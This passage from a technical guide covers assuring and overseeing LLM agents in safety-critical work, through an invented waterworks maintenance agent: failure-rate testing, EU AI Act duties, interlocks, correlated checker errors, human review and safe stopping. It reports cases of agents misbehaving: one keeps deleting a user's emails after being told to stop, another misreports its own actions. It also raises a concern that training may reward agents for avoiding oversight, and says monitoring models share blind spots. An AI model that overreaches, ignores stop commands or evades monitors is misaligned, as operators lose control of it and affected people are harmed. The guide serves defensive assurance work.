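| Target failure rate per task | Failure-free tasks | Time at 200 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 150 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 4 years |

The 95% confidence level means that an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in twenty. The chance that an agent which passes is good enough is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand.

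A good agent can also fail the test. An agent that fails 1 in 10,000 tasks, a tenth of the target rate, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tasks. The test plan can allow one failure, but the test then needs about 4,700 tasks for the same confidence.

The team can't fix the fault, rerun the test and ignore the first result. If it adjusts the agent's instructions after each failure without improving anything, an agent whose failure rate is right at the limit has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Even a fix that works can alter behaviour elsewhere. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), India's identical edition of TR 5469, notes that training data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others. So the count should restart at zero after a fix, and the report of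 the final test should list the earlier attempts.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't provide as much evidence as running new ones. Suppose a team has 300 different tasks and runs each ten times, for 3,000 runs in total. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task, the runs are worth roughly

3,000 / (1 + 9ρ)

independent tasks. With ρ at 0.5, that is 545, enough to support a rate of about 1 in 180. If the agent always does the same thing on the same task, it is 300, enough for 1 in 100.

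Repeated runs are still useful for finding inconsistency, as Rabanser and colleagues did with five runs per task. But five runs are too few to establish that an agent is reliable, because an agent that fails a task 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing all five.

Two papers from 1993 showed that testing quickly becomes impractical as the required failure rate falls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered the rates that aviation demands, such as one failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, a single copy of the software would have to run for more than 300,000 years to demonstrate that rate. They also rejected the shortcut of running several independently written versions, because showing that the versions fail independently would require testing on the same infeasible scale.

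Littlewood and Strigini concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if all that is known about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, it has only about a one-half chance of running equally long again without failing. If the invented agent ran for 15 days without failing, it would have about an even chance of doing so for another 15. An assessor who wants more confidence needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works, and little such knowledge is available for an LLM.

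### Three conditions that agents break

The calculation holds only if the test tasks resemble the real ones, the agent stays the same, and the testers can tell a success from a failure.

A test on fifteen days of work orders in May includes no frozen pipes. It measures the failure rate for May, and a larger sample from the same month would not change that. The problem is more serious when somebody chooses the inputs on purpose. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* cites a study in which language models failed to recognise 12.24% of requests outside their permitted subject, and 70.72% when the researchers disguised the requests. Each figure applies to only one population of requests. A random sample of ordinary work orders therefore provides almost no evidence about failures under attack, and the works has to rely on restricted permissions for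 that threat.

The longer the test, the harder it is to meet the condition of stability. A supplier may well replace the model during a 150-day trial, and the evidence from the old model then no longer counts in full. An agent's memory can also change its behaviour. For any role that could affect a safety function, TR 5469 considers only systems that learn before use, not while running. Saving notes from earlier tasks is not training in the technical sense, but the notes change what the agent does next. Clearing the memory before each task makes the tasks comparable, but the test then no longer covers the agent that the works will use.

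TR 5469 calls the source of a test's verdict a "test oracle". A relay position is enough for the dosing interlock, but the oracle for an agent's repair plan is a person or another model, and both make mistakes. If the oracle detects only half the failures, the works needs about 6,000 clean tasks instead of 3,000. If it wrongly reports a failure in 1 of 200 good tasks, someone has to investigate about 15 false alarms in 3,000 tasks.

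More testing cannot make up for an oracle that misreads tasks in the same way as the agent, because the oracle will approve the agent's work on those tasks. The oracle's instructions also limit which failures it can find. The position paper describes a framework that checked agents against explicit behavioural contracts and detected 5.2 to 6.8 minor violations per session. Testers without such contracts had missed all of them.

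### The EU duty of accuracy

An oracle needs a standard of correctness. Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", along with robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue that this requirement assumes a fixed standard by which each output is either right or wrong. Their example is an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, equity and fraud prevention. Two competent officials could rank the same applicants differently without either making a mistake.

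Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, point out that the Commission's request for technical standards treats accuracy as the ability to do the task the system was designed for, and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy. The EU AI Act sets no accuracy threshold. Providers choose their measures, justify them in the technical documentation, and report the expected accuracy overall and for the groups of people affected. They therefore need a defensible way to judge whether an agent did its job, even if some cases have no single right answer.

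One reply to Gardhouse and Oueslati is to measure accuracy on sub-tasks that do have right answers. An auditor can check whether the housing agent copied an applicant's income correctly, applied the eligibility rules and noticed a duplicate application. At the invented works, an engineer can check whether the agent chose a bearing that fits. These measurements help locate faults.

They aren't enough, because they leave out the decision that made the task difficult. An agent could read every housing application perfectly and still give fraud prevention so much weight that families in urgent need wait for months. Actions that are each correct can also combine to cause a failure. In the two-pump stoppage, each request named the right pump and had a valid reason, so both tasks would have received full marks even though the town lost its water.

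An average over sub-tasks can hide the errors that matter most. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of an app that claims 99.8% accuracy in detecting melanoma. The disease is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Similarly, suppose one fitter's note in 50 reports that a guard is still off (an invented figure). An agent that closes every work permit regardless of the note would be right 98% of the time, but it would close every permit where a guard was still off. The engineer should therefore report the agent's accuracy separately for the two kinds of note.

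For the part of the task with no single right answer, a provider could ask several experienced officials to review a sample and count the decisions that none of them would defend. This gives a failure rate based on whether decisions are defensible rather than correct. But experts would have to review every decision in a test of 3,000, and the method would not detect prejudices the officials share.

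Gardhouse and Oueslati want the forthcoming European standards to explain how accuracy applies to open-ended tasks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect those standards to deal mainly with procedure and let providers choose the thresholds. If that happens, a narrower version of the objection will still hold. A provider can comply without a single right answer, but it will have to make and defend the value judgements itself.

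### Putting the target on the agent or on an interlock

Suppose the works now considers giving the permit-closing tool back to the agent. The agent would close one permit a day, and the works would accept a pump being able to start with its guard off once in 1,000 years (both figures are invented). If nothing else protects the fitter, the agent must wrongly close no more than one permit in 365,000. Showing this with a failure-free test would take about 1.1 million closures, or about 3,000 years at one a day.

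A simulated test is faster. If only the notes about missing guards can lead to this accident, and they make up one note in 50, the team can test on those alone and needs about 21,900 of them, which software could process quickly. But the works receives only about seven such notes a year, so people or a language model would have to write nearly all the rest, and the result would apply only to the kinds of note they wrote.

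The alternative is a guard switch, a conventional device that prevents the pump from starting while the guard is off. If the switch fails 1 in every 1,000 times it is needed, which is at the better end of SIL 2, the agent can be allowed to wrongly close one permit a year, or 1 in 365. Testing the agent against that rate takes about 1,100 failure-free closures, or 21 notes about missing guards. The team could collect that many real notes in three years, or find them in old records.

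The works can also give the agent no credit and assume the worst case, in which it closes every permit too early. The switch then has to work daily, so the hourly scale applies. One failure in 1,000 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, at the demanding end of SIL 2. Engineers know how to design and assess a guard switch circuit to that level. As with the dosing interlock, the safety argument then doesn't depend on the agent, so changing the model doesn't undermine it.

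TR 5469 supports this choice. It sorts uses of AI by their role in safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make automated decisions |
| A2 | Part of that system, but cannot make automated decisions, as in diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only to develop the system, for a function that can decide automatically |
| B2 | Used only to develop the system, for a function that cannot |
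| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of separation and control |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. For Class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. For Class II, they cover part of what is needed, and additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, nobody knew of a sufficient set of methods when the report came out in 2024. Existing standards apply to all three classes at level D, but Class III has no accepted set of methods at levels A1 to C.

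TR 5469 expects deep learning models to fall into Class II or III. A purchased LLM is hard to place in Class II because the additional methods for that class rely heavily on analysing how the developer built the model and chose its data, which a waterworks can't do. An agent that closes permits with no guard switch is therefore at level A1 in Class III and has no accepted route to approval.

Adding the switch is not quite enough to reach level D. TR 5469 lists a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act as an example of level C, and an agent that closes permits early does this. On a strict reading, the works reaches level D only if it designs the switch for the worst the agent can do and makes sure the agent cannot disable it. These conditions correspond to the version of the calculation that gives the agent no credit.

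*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a 2022 comment by KAN, the German commission on workplace safety standards, objects that the scheme's levels ignore the actual risk from the whole system. An agent that controls the guard on a small fountain pump would get the same level as one that controls a large service pump. The classification therefore can't replace the calculation of tolerable risk, but it is useful for deciding which component the target should apply to.

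TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, has three parts. Part 1 sets requirements, including the use of conventional safety functions to protect systems that contain AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from Germany's standards body, DIN. Part 2 gives guidance, and DIN lists 26 February 2025 as the start date for both projects. Part 3 gives examples and is at the committee draft stage. Its vote and comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A works that has to decide now can use TR 5469 to justify its design, but it can't claim that the design conforms to TS 22440, which is unfinished.

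### Protective layers that fail together

The guard switch calculation multiplied the agent's failure rate by the switch's. This is valid only if the switch is no more likely to fail on days when the agent fails than on other days.

Suppose two protective layers each miss 1% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, both miss 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats the other layer as well. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and write the shared fraction as β. With *q* as the failure rate of each layer, the chance that both miss is

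β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)² = 0.1% + 0.0081% ≈ 0.11%

This is eleven times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would leave the total at about 0.1%, so the works would gain more by finding out what the layers have in common.

A second language model that checks the first may well share its failures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models on questions from two leaderboards and on a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated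 errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). As models became more capable, their mistakes became more alike, and models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Buying the checker from a different supplier may therefore help less than purchasers expect.

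Neither result gives a value for β at the waterworks. The researchers tested mostly exam-style answers from models that are now at least a year old. Also, 60% is how often two models agree when both are wrong, whereas the waterworks needs to know how often the checker misses an error the agent has made. It can measure this by collecting the agent's real mistakes and giving them to the checker. Mistakes planted by engineers are a poorer test because they may be easy for models to spot.

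The guard switch doesn't use notes as input, so an ambiguous note can't affect it. The switch and the agent can still fail from the same cause. A fitter in a hurry might tape the switch down to test the pump and then type "guard on", which defeats both layers at once. An analyst should look for people, power supplies and records that two layers have in common, as well as shared software.

### A safety bound for three layers

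Correlation has the opposite effect when every layer has to succeed. In the position paper's architecture, a user layer checks the plan against the instructions and policies, an operational layer checks that current conditions are within the approved limits, and a functional layer controls the execution. None of them is a backup for another, because a plan that complies with every policy is still unsafe if the agent carries it out in the wrong conditions. If the layers tend to fail on the same tasks, fewer tasks fail overall than if they failed independently.

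Let *p*_U, *p*_O and *p*_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional layers do their jobs. Without any assumption about how their failures are related, the paper gives a lower bound:

P(safe) ≥ *p*_U + *p*_O + *p*_F − 2

This simply subtracts each layer's failure rate from one. With more information, the chain rule of probability gives an exact value:

P(safe) = *p*_U × *p*_O|U × *p*_F|OU

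Here *p*_O|U is the probability that the operational layer works when the user layer has worked, and *p*_F|OU is the probability that the functional layer works when the other two have.

The paper uses the example of a care-home robot with illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for its three layers. The lower bound on the overall probability is 0.77. If the layers fail independently, the overall probability is 0.787. If earlier checks remove plans that would have caused trouble later, raising the conditional values to 0.94 and 0.96, it is 0.857. The other layers can't make up for a weak one. If the operational layer drops to 0.75, the lower bound falls to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99 only brings it back to 0.73.

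Two parts of the example need correcting. The paper's further formula, which adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together, gives an upper bound, not the tighter lower bound the paper claims. In the paper's own figures, the formula gives 0.830 and the full calculation gives 0.826. The paper also gives two different exact values for the same system, 0.826 and 0.857, because its inputs conflict. A conditional value of 0.94 implies that the user and operational layers fail together in 4.3% of cases, but the other calculation assumes 2%. An assessor can still use the simple lower bound and the chain rule.

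Even the best figure, 0.857, is far below the targets in this field. At that rate, an agent that does 200 tasks a day would do about 29 of them unsafely. To show 99.9% with the simple lower bound, the failure rates of the three layers must add up to no more than 0.1%, for instance 1 in 3,000 for each layer. For 95% confidence in all three rates at once, the works would need about 12,300 tasks with no failure in any layer. If testers could judge the safety of whole tasks directly, about 3,000 would be enough. Separate figures for each layer have other uses, such as finding the weak one, but they require more testing.

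The estimates are also hard to produce, because each step of an agent's work depends on earlier steps and standard formulas that treat observations as independent don't apply. The paper lists statistical methods that tolerate some dependence, but says none yet handles changing behaviour, different kinds of layer and a shared model together. It describes its formulas as "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates". Anyone who finds these formulas in a supplier's safety documents should ask how the supplier estimated the inputs.

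### Reliability profiles in finance

Readers can't interpret a failure rate without knowing the conditions under which it was measured. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes a standard record for both. Hsu is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks, and several of his co-authors work at MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks.

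A profile applies to one deployed agent, including its model version, tools, credentials and settings. It makes a claim about how the agent performs within a boundary that the draft writes as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

D is the deployment and T is its autonomy tier. O is the domain it works in, A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. The profile adds the evidence, the minimum performance levels ("floors"), the period for which the claim is valid, and the issuer's identity.

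The autonomy tiers run from T0, where the agent only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts without real-time approval and software blocks anything outside its limits. The invented maintenance agent orders cheap parts on its own, which resembles T4, but control-room staff carry out its isolation requests, which is closer to T2, where a person approves every material action. A profile that gave the agent one tier would misdescribe one of these activities, so the works would do better to make a separate claim for each.

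Nobody may issue a profile for an agent that fails a safety floor, however well it performs otherwise, so a good average can't hide a dangerous weakness. In the permit example, an agent that scored 98% overall but caught none of the missing guards would fail a floor set for those notes.

The draft distinguishes three levels of assurance. At Level 1, the institution asserts its claim and compiles existing evidence. At Level 2, it tests the agent in the environment where the agent works. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. A separate benchmark result allows comparison between institutions under common conditions. A purchaser should not read that result as a failure rate for its own tasks.

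None of these levels reduces the number of tasks needed. A floor of one failure in 1,000 tasks still takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure, whoever runs them. But many of the claims in a profile are not about rates. A single failure disproves the claim that an agent cannot use a forbidden tool, but not a claimed rate of 1 in 1,000. For software platforms on which staff build their own agents, Hsu and colleagues base such absolute claims on the design of the controls and use hostile testing to look for counterexamples. The works could treat its permissions the same way and keep the long statistical tests for what depends on the model's judgement.

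## Providing human oversight and a safe way to stop

At the invented waterworks, a supervisor approves each pump isolation before control-room staff carry it out. The permit system can make the agent wait for that approval, but it can't ensure that the supervisor reads the request, notices a mistake in it, or knows what to do if the agent has to stop halfway through a repair.

### Article 14 in the middle of a task

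Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. Article 14(4) lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Suppose the maintenance agent has read the vibration record of pump 2, concluded that a bearing is worn, and asked to isolate the pump. While the request waits for the supervisor, the duties mean the following:

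- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies. The supervisor needs to know from the provider's tests that the agent sometimes misreads fitters' notes. The supervisor also needs a screen that shows which tasks are open and which calls the agent keeps repeating.
- (b) Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. If the last 200 requests were sound, it is hard to doubt this one. The provider can help by showing live sensor readings beside the agent's stated reason.
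- (c) Interpret the output correctly. "Worn bearing" is the model's inference from a vibration record, and the supervisor must be able to tell it from an inspection result. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence. As Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, note, a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer.
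- (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output. A supervisor who refuses the isolation also needs to say how far the refusal goes. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. Otherwise the agent may simply ask again with a different reason.
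- (e) Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is easy before the isolation and harder just after it, when the pump is already out of service.

### Whether people can have this kind of control

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that these duties assume a form of control that is hard to establish for agents. According to the paper, Article 14(4) assumes that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, and that people can halt the agent and reverse what it has done.

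They doubt that people can follow agents that work at superhuman speed, sometimes alongside other agents, and whose reasoning nobody understands well. At the invented works, the agent makes a call about every 29 seconds, which is slow enough for a supervisor to follow. The supervisor also doesn't need to understand the model's reasoning, because the plant's instruments show which pumps are running. The doubt is better founded for an agent that makes hundreds of calls a minute, or for a decision that no instrument can check, such as who should get housing assistance.

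Even a slow agent with a complete log can be hard to follow. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a technology company to run three tasks at once with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its steps. Of the 31 attempts that did not end in a timeout or technical error, the person and the agent together got 16 wrong. In one of these, a participant ordering food believed a log entry saying that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart held only two. An overseer therefore needs to see the state of the system the agent is acting on as well as the agent's account of it.

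Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a kill-switch needs triggers specified in advance, which is difficult for an agent in novel situations. This is true of automatic shut-offs, but Article 14 requires a procedure that a person can use, and a person can react to something nobody foresaw. Automatic triggers can also respond to plant states, such as a loss of flow.

A stop is unreliable if it depends on the agent's cooperation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after being told to stop. A dependable stop, like the agent's permissions, has to work outside the model. The scaffold blocks further calls, the permit system revokes the agent's credential, and both do the same for any scripts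 or other agents the agent has started. Nannini and colleagues raise the concern that reinforcement learning may reward agents for avoiding oversight, which is another reason to keep the stop outside the model's control.

Gardhouse and colleagues are largely right about reversal. Undoing an action requires a defined safe state to return to, and nobody can take back a secret that an agent has emailed to a customer. But the Act may require less than they suggest. An overseer must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, so a provider could argue that it complies if a supervisor can refuse an irreversible action beforehand. That argument depends on the supervisor noticing what is wrong with the action.

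They also identify a gap in the deployer's duties, which include appointing competent overseers and following the provider's instructions but don't clearly require the deployer to implement complex oversight measures. A provider can narrow this gap by building the approval step into the software or making it an explicit condition in the instructions. But vendors that want to sell agents as labour-saving have little reason to write demanding instructions.

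### Four ways to review an agent's work

Gardhouse and colleagues add that oversight can cost so much that it defeats the purpose of using an agent. The cost depends heavily on what people review and when. With invented figures, the works could choose among these arrangements:

| Arrangement | What people review each day | Time per day | Prevents harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 3,000 calls at 30 seconds each | 25 hours | Yes, if the reviewer notices the error |
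| Approval of selected actions | 10 isolation requests at 3 minutes each | 30 minutes | The same, but only for isolations |
| Review after the fact | One call in twenty (150) at 30 seconds each | 75 minutes | Only by preventing repeats |
| Supervision by exception | 50 calls flagged by software, at 30 seconds each | 25 minutes | Only if the flag comes in time |

If people had to approve every call, a single reviewer working around the clock would fall an hour further behind each day. With seven hours of reviewing per shift, the works would need four reviewers, each making up to 840 decisions a shift. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that repeated approval requests lead to "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

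Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

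Approving only selected actions takes far less time than approving every action, provided that someone can define the selection. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Software can enforce a list of critical actions with rules like those for isolation requests, but a pause for ambiguity is harder to enforce because the agent must first recognise the ambiguity. For example, the agent that read "bearing in, guard to follow" as the end of the job didn't recognise that the note was ambiguous, so it didn't ask.

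Review after the fact doesn't delay the work, and it suits actions that are easy to undo, such as ordering a standard part. It catches few individual errors. If the agent makes three wrong calls a day, a random check of one call in twenty will include a wrong call about once a week.

Under supervision by exception, the agent works until an alarm or an odd result attracts a person's attention. Users seem to move towards this approach as they gain experience. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's study of millions of interactions found that new users let its coding agent, Claude Code, act without any approvals about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions more than 40% of the time. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. This could be sensible, since it lets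 them focus on problems. But an interruption shows only that a user noticed something, and the study's figures don't measure how many faults users missed.

### How many faults people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 were wrong, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. To measure how often users catch bad requests, researchers have to show them some that are already known to be bad.

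Anthropic compared manual approval with automated review when it made automated review the default on several plans in August 2026. According to the website Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and an automated classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer at the invented works who spent 30 seconds on each call would reach 50 prompts in 25 minutes.

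These results come from a company that was promoting the classifier, and isolation requests may be easier to judge than shell commands. The classifier also let 116 dangerous commands through. Still, the decline over a session is a serious problem for any plan that relies on one person approving calls all day.

Yan tested three oversight arrangements on 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks ("overreach"). The first group was asked to approve each action. The second group saw only the requests that a model had not already allowed. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

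| | Every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

The people who set rules blocked the least overreach because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the resulting requests. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions without anyone having to decide again. Therefore, if the works knows that the agent should never do something, it should remove the permission instead of adding a prompt.

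The approval rates overstate the danger because some unrequested actions are harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved. Excluding that call, the group asked to approve every action let through 66 of 204 overreach requests, or 32%. The participants also had no real money or messages at stake.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied faults in finished work. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it contained a "silent" defect that passed the check. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

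Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

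Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The samples are small, and detection varied from 8% to 75% between programming tasks, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that an incident at the works would make supervisors more careful only briefly.

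Better information improves human oversight less than one might hope. After trying several designs, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among developers aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. These are self-reports from volunteers, and they don't show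 that awareness causes carelessness. But they give the works little reason to treat a training course as proof that its supervisors will catch mistakes.

### Choosing calls and testing the reviewers

The works can make much better use of the same 75 minutes a day than checking a random twentieth of all calls. It can spend 3 minutes on each of the 10 isolation requests, which takes half an hour, and use the remaining 45 minutes to check 90 calls at 30 seconds each. Software could choose 45 of these for unusual features, such as a pump the agent has never worked on, a repeated call, or a reading that contradicts the agent's conclusion. The other 45 could be all the calls from three randomly chosen tasks of 15 calls each.

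Reviewing random tasks is meant to catch faults that the software fails to flag. Reviewers should read each task in full, because a permit request can look sound until they read the fitter's note from six calls earlier. At three a day, the works would need almost three years to review 3,000 random tasks. If reviewers noticed every fault, 3,000 reviews without a reported fault would support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. If they noticed only 40% of faults, the same result would support a rate below about 1 in 400.

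An assessor therefore has to know how good the reviewers are. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into practical checks. The seven checks for human oversight include confirming that an operator can take control at any time, that supervisors can intervene, and that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions. The paper classifies all seven as controls, meaning safeguards such as procedures and documents, rather than empirical tests, so a team that approved every request without reading it could pass them all.

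The missing test is whether supervisors catch known faults placed in the review queue. The works could add one faulty isolation request a day, drawn from the agent's real past mistakes where possible. The request might name the wrong pump or rely on an old sensor reading. The permit system must discard it even if the supervisor approves it. If supervisors catch all of the first 29, the works can claim with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten faults of those kinds. The works should also count the good requests that supervisors refuse, since a supervisor who refuses everything would also pass the test.

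The planted faults make errors more common than usual, which may keep supervisors alert. If so, the result applies only while the works continues to plant them. The works should also report results for each supervisor and each hour of the shift, because an average could hide one person who approves everything or a steep decline after the first half-hour.

### Stopping after an isolation

Suppose pump 2 is supplying the town, pump 1 is on standby, and the agent has an extra tool for asking staff to start a pump (all details are invented). The agent asks staff to isolate pump 2, and they do. Its next call would ask them to start pump 1, but a supervisor presses the stop button first.

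The rule that one service pump must remain available does not prevent this, because pump 1 is available but not running. The interlock has shut off the chemical feed. The town is using stored water, which will last 90 minutes. The fitter is safe as long as pump 2 stays isolated, but the customers need a running pump.

Reversing the agent's steps would end the isolation and restart pump 2. This would restore the flow quickly if nobody has touched the pump, but it could injure the fitter if they have already opened it. The agent's log doesn't show what the fitter has done since the last call, so someone has to check with the fitter first, and software should not undo an isolation just by reversing the steps.

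The alternative is to hold everything as it is and pass the task to an operator, who starts pump 1 manually. The operator needs to know that pump 2 is isolated, that there is no flow, that stored water will last 90 minutes and that pump 1 is ready. The scaffold should compile this from the log and the plant's instruments, because the model has stopped and its account may be wrong. Holding is safe only if a qualified person takes over before the water runs out.

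That may be difficult if the supervisor stops the whole agent rather than one task. If tasks stay open for an average of two days waiting for parts, about 400 are open at any time. The handover list must put tasks with isolated pumps at the top. The stop must also freeze requests that staff have not yet carried out, or an operator could isolate another pump after everyone believes the agent has stopped.

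Changing the order of the steps avoids most of the problem:

| Agent stops after | If it isolates pump 2 first | If it starts pump 1 first |
|---|---|---|
| Staff complete the first request | No flow | Both pumps running |
| Staff complete the second request | Pump 1 supplies the town | Pump 1 supplies the town |

If pump 1 is started first, the supervisor can stop the agent at either point without cutting off the town's water. The permit system should block staff from isolating pump 2 until a flow meter shows that pump 1 is delivering water, since they might otherwise carry out the two requests in the wrong order. The plant must also be able to run both pumps together for a few minutes.

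For the same reason, irreversible steps should come as late as possible. If a supplier won't take back a custom-made bearing, the agent should order it only after the fitter has confirmed the size. The works can then reserve handover for interruptions that still leave something unfinished, and reverse steps when a person has confirmed that it is safe. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show more clearly whether an action can be reversed, which would help the supervisor see which approvals deserve the most time.

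An engineer can test the stop in a simulation by halting the agent after each of the 15 calls in a task and checking that no further call runs. The engineer then measures how long an operator takes to restore a safe state, working only from the handover list, and compares this with the time available.

### When there is no safe stopping point

A step has no safe stopping point if stopping the agent there would lead to harm that no person or device could prevent in time. In another invented version of the example, the agent sets the speed of pump 1 every few seconds to match demand. If the agent stops and the pump keeps its last speed, pressure may rise dangerously as demand falls overnight. Shutting the pump down protects the pipes but eventually leaves the town without water. Either option delays the harm, but if little water is stored, the delay may be only a few minutes.

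Some steps of this kind can be combined into one operation that ordinary software completes in full. For the pump changeover, a single tool could start pump 1, confirm the flow and then take pump 2 out of service. The stop button would then take effect before or after the changeover, but not during it.

An agent that continuously controls a plant needs a conventional controller to take over the moment the agent stops. Without one, a high-risk agent in this role can't halt in a safe state, and its provider can't meet Article 14(4)(e) just by adding a stop button.

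## Keeping records and deciding when a change needs new approval

Suppose a supervisor at the invented waterworks stops the agent because it asked to isolate the wrong pump. The model may have misread the work order, a sensor reading may have been out of date, or someone may have edited the agent's instructions the day before. An investigator can tell these causes apart only from records that existed before the fault. The response also depends on the cause, since the works can correct a misread work order in a minute, but a change to the agent itself may require a new assessment.

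### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help identify situations that may create a risk or lead to a substantial modification. They must also support the provider's monitoring after release and the deployer's monitoring during use.

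The article specifies minimum record contents only for remote biometric identification. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. The provider of a maintenance agent has to derive its own list from its risk assessment and the system's intended purpose, as aai-institute's *Record keeping* explains.

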